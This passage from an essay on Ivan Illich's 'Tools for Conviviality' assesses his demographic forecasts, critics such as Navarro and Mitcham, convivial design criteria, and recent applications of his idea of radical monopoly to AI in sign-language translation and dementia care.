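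Brazilians had smaller families anyway. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world average at 4.8 births per woman in 1970 and 2.2 in 2024, and lists Brazil, India and Mexico among the countries that have fallen below 2.1, the level at which each generation roughly replaces itself. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, gives a figure of 1.8 for the region in 2024. In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity had probably dropped below replacement that year, according to Kurs' *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026).

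The likely causes of the fertility decline count against Illich more than the decline itself does. Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* names three: women's access to education and paid work, lower child mortality, and the rising cost of bringing up children. The United Nations report adds the spread of new ideas about family size, and explains that children cost more partly because parents invest more in their schooling and health care. Parents in a schooled, industrial society therefore had fewer children partly because they had come to want more of the schooling and health care that Illich told them to distrust.

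Schooling also seems to have given women more control over their lives, whereas Illich had expected it to make people passive. Australia's fertility began to fall among women born in the mid-nineteenth century. Researchers at the University of Melbourne link this fall to the universal education of girls, which let women rather than men take charge of decisions about children.

His fear of force was better founded. China and India both coerced people, so not all of the decline in birth rates was voluntary. But the demographer Peter McDonald, in the World Economic Forum's *This is one of the most important but least recognized achievements in human history* (2018), points out that birth rates fell in much the same way in Latin America, where governments were generally less forceful. He infers that the harsher Asian programmes were unnecessary. If McDonald is right, voluntary decline was possible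 in countries that were building schools, hospitals and highways as fast as they could.

Illich had given the world one decade to adopt contraception, but it took about five decades. Meanwhile the population roughly doubled, to 8.2 billion in 2024. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that it will keep growing, mainly because so many people today are young, and peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

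His forecast of worsening starvation by 1985 also failed. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about 130 million deaths in great famines between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The annual toll fell from 1.3 million to less than 0.2 million, even though the population was much larger. The count covers only famines that killed at least 100,000 people, so it leaves out chronic hunger, which still affected around 645 million people in 2025 according to *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, published by the World Food Programme and four other UN agencies.

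Ethiopia suffered a famine in 1983–85, while its government was fighting a civil war. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes modern famines mostly to war and political oppression, and notes that the food available per person has risen dramatically. During the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, a year after Illich's book, food prices soared even though the food supply per person had not fallen significantly. Floods made traders and households expect a shortage, and their buying helped to create one. However, the World Peace Foundation reports a recent rise in famine deaths, which it connects with crises such as the one in Sudan.

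These failures also weaken Illich's belief that convivial tools could be truly effective in one field only if people used them in all the important ones. Contraception spread without that general change, so the balances are less tightly linked than he thought, and a society can apparently correct one while the others get worse. He also wanted people to limit their consumption voluntarily, and his pessimism about that has held up much better.

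### What it means for a tool to escape control

Illich insists that only persons have ends, but he sometimes writes as if tools had wills of their own. He compares the toolmaker to the sorcerer's apprentice and warns that a tool can become man's master and then his executioner. When he writes that tools "escape political control", he means that people can no longer decide together how large a tool should grow or whether to keep it.

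This loss also affects the people at the top. General Motors' designers could only build cars that fitted the existing roads, and most engineers in a large plant had no more say than the workers in what its energy was used for. In Illich's account of polarization, a small elite decides who gets to use a large tool and takes most of the benefit, but even that elite may be unable to make the tool smaller.

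To regain control of its tools, a society has to set both the outer limits needed for survival and narrower limits that suit the life it wants. A government that enforced only the outer limits would be the bureaucratic Leviathan Illich feared, with experts keeping production just below the point of destruction.

Illich argued that experts cannot choose the narrower limits, because scientists can find out what a human body endures but not what people are willing to put up with. A city's residents might prefer a speed limit of 20 miles an hour even if they could survive 60. He expected people to agree more easily on the survival limits, since most can say what damage they refuse to inflict on their children.

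Communities would need evidence for both decisions, and Illich called the work of providing it "counterfoil research". This research would detect early signs that a tool was becoming destructive and help to design tools that keep the balances. It would do this by comparing the distances, periods, populations and energy that a tool requires with those natural to a family, workplace, city or state. Ordinary research and development, by contrast, aims at better products, and systems analysis aims to protect people so that they can go on consuming.

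It would also identify who gets hurt first and help them recognise their common interest. A study of slower traffic in Calcutta, for example, might examine who would gain if nobody could exceed 10 miles an hour. Pedestrians, cyclists and small traders might then realise that they were on the same side.

Illich only sketched the method. Apart from the speed of vehicles, he gives almost no natural scale that anyone could measure, and later authors had to attempt a measure of conviviality. He also needed a public able to weigh the findings, although he believed overprogramming had taught people to distrust their own judgement. He expected a sudden crisis to break that habit, with small groups already prepared to explain in ordinary language what had gone wrong.

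## Criticism, revision and use for artificial intelligence, 1972–2026

Many of Illich's critics on the left agreed that hospitals, schools and traffic were failing people, but they blamed whoever owned and ran them. Mitcham likewise distinguishes socialists, who think the harm from industrial technology comes from the social setting in which people use machines, from "artifactists", his politer name for Luddites, who think it comes from the machines themselves. Illich was an artifactist in this sense. He had been arguing with the left since 1972, when he showed his drafts to Chilean socialists in Cuernavaca and the commentators of *Esprit* in Paris.

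### Who owns the tools

Vicente Navarro, a Marxist scholar of health policy, criticized Illich's writing on medicine in 1975. He argued that doctors and health officials manage people's dependence but do not create it. In his account, people have no control over their work because somebody else owns the workplace, so they look for satisfaction in consumption, including medical care. On this view, breaking the medical profession's monopoly would leave the cause of this dependence in place, and urging people to look after their own health would distract them from the working conditions that make them ill.

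De Sousa Santos was Illich's friend but disagreed with him, and Illich told him he was too much of a Marxist. When Illich debated educational reform with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire at CIDOC, de Sousa Santos took Freire's side. He came from Portugal, then a dictatorship, where the fight for universal education was part of the fight for democracy. He could not accept that people should abolish schools merely because they would never reach everyone. He also wrote a long commentary on *Energy and Equity*, which Illich included in the German, Dutch and Portuguese editions. De Sousa Santos later lost track of the commentary, but republished it in November 2026 with a new note, "Fifty Years Later".

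Portugal is an awkward case for Illich. His theory of the two watersheds allows for a country with too little schooling, and about a quarter of the Portuguese could not read in 1970. Yet he also listed compulsory school systems among the tools that are destructive whoever owns them, which implies that no country would gain from one.

Illich accepted public ownership of the means of production, but thought the public must also decide what kinds of tools to allow. He argued that ownership means little when nobody can control the tool. A workers' commune that took over a motorway network would inherit the same distances and need for cars. In a passage that the writer L. M. Sacasas (2026) posted online, Illich says that once industry threatens society in this way, "no form of management can make such fundamental destruction serve a social purpose".

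Brasília supports Illich, because a government built it and its chief architect, Oscar Niemeyer, was a communist, yet the city depends on cars. Leão (2023), in *Imagination lost*, calls the Brazilian capital the ideal type of a city shaped by motor vehicles. Its flat land would suit cyclists, but its planners laid it out in large blocks joined by fast roads, and most parts have no pavements. A Marxist could answer that the same government was courting foreign car makers, so private profit helped to decide what kind of city it built. Both sides can be right, since public ownership doesn't make a motorway walkable, but car makers have a strong say in whether a country builds motorways, and Illich wrote little about how to overcome them.

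### Mitcham's objections

Philosophers were slow to join the argument. Mitcham counted 25 dissertations on Illich up to 1988, 16 of them in education and one in philosophy. In 1989, Anthony Weston published the first article in English to discuss *Tools for Conviviality* philosophically. Mitcham's own essay, first published in 1991, is sympathetic but raises objections.

He thinks Illich's word "tool", like the American philosopher John Dewey's, covers too much, because a hammer and a ministry become harmful in different ways. One can ask how much energy a machine uses and what controls it, but for an institution, the number of people who deal with one another and the way the chain of command works matter more. The things Illich criticises usually combine machines and institutions, as cars do with their highways and traffic laws, which partly answers the objection. But it still damages Illich's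 plan for setting limits, because a school system has no equivalent of a top speed.

Mitcham also doubts Illich's claim that conviviality is "independent of the level of technology of the tool". A hand tool gets both its energy and its guidance from the user. Someone who swings a dull axe feels the blow bounce back and hears a thud instead of a crack, and so knows without instruction that the blade needs sharpening. A power tool gets its energy from elsewhere, so the user feels less and relies more on gauges and training. Mitcham extends the comparison to electronic devices, where the guidance also comes from the machine. If this is right, conviviality does depend on the level of technology, and traditional tools are more convivial than modern machines.

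The bicycle is a good counterexample. Illich's friend Jean Robert (2023), in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking*, points out that bicycles and the first motor cars used the same late-nineteenth-century engineering, and that he could not build either in his backyard. Yet Illich thought only the bicycle was convivial. Mitcham himself allows that personal computers may give people back some of the control that steam-powered machinery took away. Whether a tool is convivial seems to depend on how much power it puts beyond the user's control, which is only loosely related to how advanced it is.

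Mitcham's last objection concerns justice. Illich held that a just society restricts one person's liberty only for the sake of other people's equal liberty, a principle close to John Stuart Mill's. He concluded that such a society must exclude tools that by their nature prevent this liberty. Mitcham objects that a principle forbidding harm doesn't establish what people should do instead. A ban on motorways, for example, doesn't require anyone to build a footpath. He also argues that if people naturally live in communities, protecting a community may sometimes matter more than protecting individual liberty. He adds that Mill's principle has become a defence of the technological individualism that Illich disliked.

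The point about commands weakens Illich's case only a little, because he mainly wanted "negative design criteria", meaning rules about what not to build. A harder problem is that both sides can appeal to liberty. A speed limit of 15 miles an hour restricts drivers and frees cyclists, and removing it does the reverse. Equal liberty cannot settle the matter until somebody decides how much each freedom counts. Illich left such decisions to communities, through politics and law. This is reasonable, but the limits then come from a vote rather than from Mill's principle.

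### From tools to systems

A vote on tools needs citizens who can stand back from their tools and judge them. By the 1980s Illich doubted that such citizens existed. Leão quotes a conversation with Cayley, published in 1992, in which Illich said the book had come as close as he could get around 1972 to principles for political action. He feared that "many of the things which made me believe in this have changed".

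Cayley explains the change in a 2021 essay, reposted as the P2P Foundation's *Ivan Illich on the Transition Towards an Age of Systems*. Illich told him that in the 1970s he had still been thinking of "someone who stood in front of large institutions" and hoped to use them for his own purposes. Such a person could see that schools were failing and vote to make them voluntary. Illich had since come to believe that people had become parts of the systems they used and could no longer stand outside them. Cayley illustrates this by contrasting a hammer, which a person uses, with a network, which a person joins.

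Illich based this on a history of the idea of a tool. Aristotle used the same word for a hand and for the tool it holds. According to Robert, writers in the 12th century began to treat a craftsman's tools as separate from his hand, and scholastic philosophers added an "instrumental cause" to Aristotle's four kinds of cause. Illich called the distance between tool and user "distality". This distance lets a person pick up a tool for some purpose and put it down again.

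Illich thought the age of tools ended between about 1970 and 1980. Robert connects its end with the spread of terms from cybernetics and systems analysis into ordinary speech. He argues that people who accept a description of themselves as immune systems eventually become sub-systems of a worldwide biomedical system.

The philosopher Martin Fortier opposed the idea of distality and thought a lack of empirical evidence could defeat it. He has a point, since new vocabulary doesn't show that people can no longer stand back from what they use. Berliners were still slowing their traffic and returning to bicycles long after the age of tools had supposedly ended.

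Illich also wavered in dating the break. Mitcham (2023), in *Postscript*, reports that in 1993 Illich paid tribute to Jacques Ellul, the French theorist of technological society, whose work he had discovered in the 1960s. Illich said that Ellul had helped him identify the threshold at which institutions "absorb, conceptually and physically, the client into the tool". If so, he had part of the idea before he wrote *Tools for Conviviality*. The habitual passenger in *Energy and Equity*, who can imagine no relief except more transport, is already partly absorbed in this way.

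Leão adds a third watershed, beyond which people stop noticing the damage and expect more technology to repair it. His example is the belief that electric cars are a solution to climate change. This theory seems hard to disprove, since anyone who thinks electric cars do some good counts as further evidence for it.

### Turning the threats into criteria

Designers have found Illich's 1973 scheme easier to use than his later theory. In *Exploring Design To Environment Methods Though Grassroots Initiatives*, Rio and Tyl (2021) present the six threats as a framework for engineers who want to design within limits, and describe several attempts to put conviviality into practice. Voinea grouped six criteria under two headings, personal autonomy (including flexibility and transparency) and social cohesion (including sharing and creativity). Lizarralde and Tyl wrote design guidelines.

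Andrea Vetter's "matrix of convivial technology", published in 2018, is for groups that favour degrowth, a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. It has five dimensions: how a technology affects relations between people, who can access it, how far they can adapt it, how it interacts with living things, and whether it suits its purpose and place. Users consider each dimension for the technology's materials, production, use and infrastructure. They place the technology between pairs of opposite descriptions and don't calculate a total score.

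Criteria like these can identify a tool that is hard to repair or needs an expert to run it. They are less likely to reveal a radical monopoly, which depends on what has happened to the alternatives to the tool. A small, cheap, easily repaired car might do well on most of the criteria and still belong to a traffic system that makes walking impossible, so an assessor would have to look at the whole town to find the monopoly.

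Rio and Tyl planned to test Illich's framework and three others on people who design and repair things in French community workshops, then take the responses to professional eco-designers. Their paper describes the method but has no results. It also describes Atelier Paysan, a French cooperative whose working practice resembles Illich's counterfoil research. Farmers there develop their own equipment with help from engineers, and they debate whether a technology, such as automated weeding, meets a real need before they build it.

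### Tool AI and agentic AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply Illich's idea of convivial tools to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if companies develop it in an economy organised around endless growth. Citing *Tools for Conviviality*, they distinguish "tool AI", which people use to solve specific problems and which can be convivial, from "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's behalf and cannot be convivial if it reduces their autonomy. They want governments to prioritise tool AI, and point to the "scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed, which would explain the world without acting on it.

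O'Neill and colleagues estimate how fast AI's capabilities and funding are growing. They also compare 417 occupations and find that in 2013 the jobs most open to automation tended to be less satisfying, a pattern that had weakened or even reversed by 2023. Neither result shows whether tool AI leaves people freer than agentic AI does.

Illich offers some support for the distinction, since he wanted tools that people work with rather than tools that work for them. An AI agent also supplies much of its own guidance, which puts it at the far end of Mitcham's scale. But Illich's main example of a radical monopoly is the car, which takes no initiative.

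An AI system that only answers questions, and never acts on its own, could still fail Illich's test that a tool's existence must not oblige anyone to use it. Employers might come to expect everyone to do as much work as people who use the system. Schools might set homework on the assumption that every pupil has it, and public offices might close the counters where clerks used to explain the forms. Anyone who preferred to manage without it would then be in the same position as the barefoot Latin Americans whom employers turned away.

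Some tool AI would pass this test. O'Neill and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Like insulin, it takes away nothing that ordinary people used to do for themselves. Whether an AI creates a radical monopoly therefore depends on what it displaces and whether people can refuse it. Being an agent doesn't by itself make an AI a radical monopoly, though an agent that does more of people's work may well displace more.

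The old dispute over ownership also extends to AI. O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the leading AI laboratories into non-profit bodies under collective ownership, or placing AI development under national or international control. By Illich's argument, a publicly owned AI could have as radical a monopoly as a private one. Their proposal to cap the energy or computing power that AI may use is closer to his idea of a limit, but a cap on total use would not stop a school or an office from making AI compulsory.

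### Sign-language translation and dementia care

Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, think a radical monopoly is very likely in AI translation for Deaf people, because institutions bring in the software to replace human interpreters rather than work alongside them. Once an employer or public service assumes the software is good enough, hearing people have less reason to learn to sign. Deaf people have to sign in a way the software can recognise, and may give up regional variants and nuances that it misses. Seron and Fynes note that BOBSL, a popular British dataset for training such systems, consists of interpreters signing for broadcasts. An older collection, the BSL Corpus, contains informal conversations between people from different regions.

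They base their prediction on philosophical argument, drawing mostly on Ellul, and have no data on Deaf users. They call for Deaf-led research into how people experience and adapt to these systems.

Illich's concept doesn't fit the case exactly, because Deaf people can go on signing to one another and professional interpreting is itself a service. The software threatens hearing people's willingness to learn to sign and Deaf people's chance of getting a human interpreter. One could check the second threat by comparing how often an institution books interpreters before and after it adopts the software. The result might be encouraging in places where nobody could get an interpreter before.

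Seron and Fynes think AI could help Deaf people if they take part in designing it. They also praise Be My Eyes, an app that lets people with impaired vision choose between AI and a sighted volunteer. As long as volunteers are available, users have an alternative to the AI, so it has no radical monopoly.

In dementia care, there may not be enough people to provide that alternative. Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, calculate that a programme with one case officer for every 40 patients would need 25,000 officers to cover Britain's nearly one million people with dementia. They expect conversational AI systems to take on part of the work, such as routine check-ups. They worry that such a system could help a patient in practical ways while relatives and carers withdraw.

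Calvo and Peters recommend that designers study families and communities as well as individual users, find out what automation does to relationships, and involve patients and carers throughout. They also want designers to consider whether more human workers would be a better solution, and cite the community health workers of India, Brazil and Peru, who resemble the barefoot doctors Illich admired. One earlier project they describe comes close to what they want. It used voice-assistant exercises to help people with early dementia and their carers practise mindfulness together.

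Calvo and Peters make a conceptual argument and report no trial of their own. They know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's terms (Vetter's matrix is more a guide for discussion than a measure), so they suggest using questionnaires from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and good relations with others. Researchers have already validated these questionnaires, but Calvo and Peters acknowledge that individuals' self-reports cannot show what happens to a family or a community.

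Self-determination theory defines autonomy as acting willingly, not as being independent or in control. Most drivers drive willingly, yet Illich still held that cars had a radical monopoly. Similarly, a patient who is content with an AI companion could score high on autonomy even after every human alternative has gone. To detect a radical monopoly, researchers would also have to ask whether the patient could still get help from a person.
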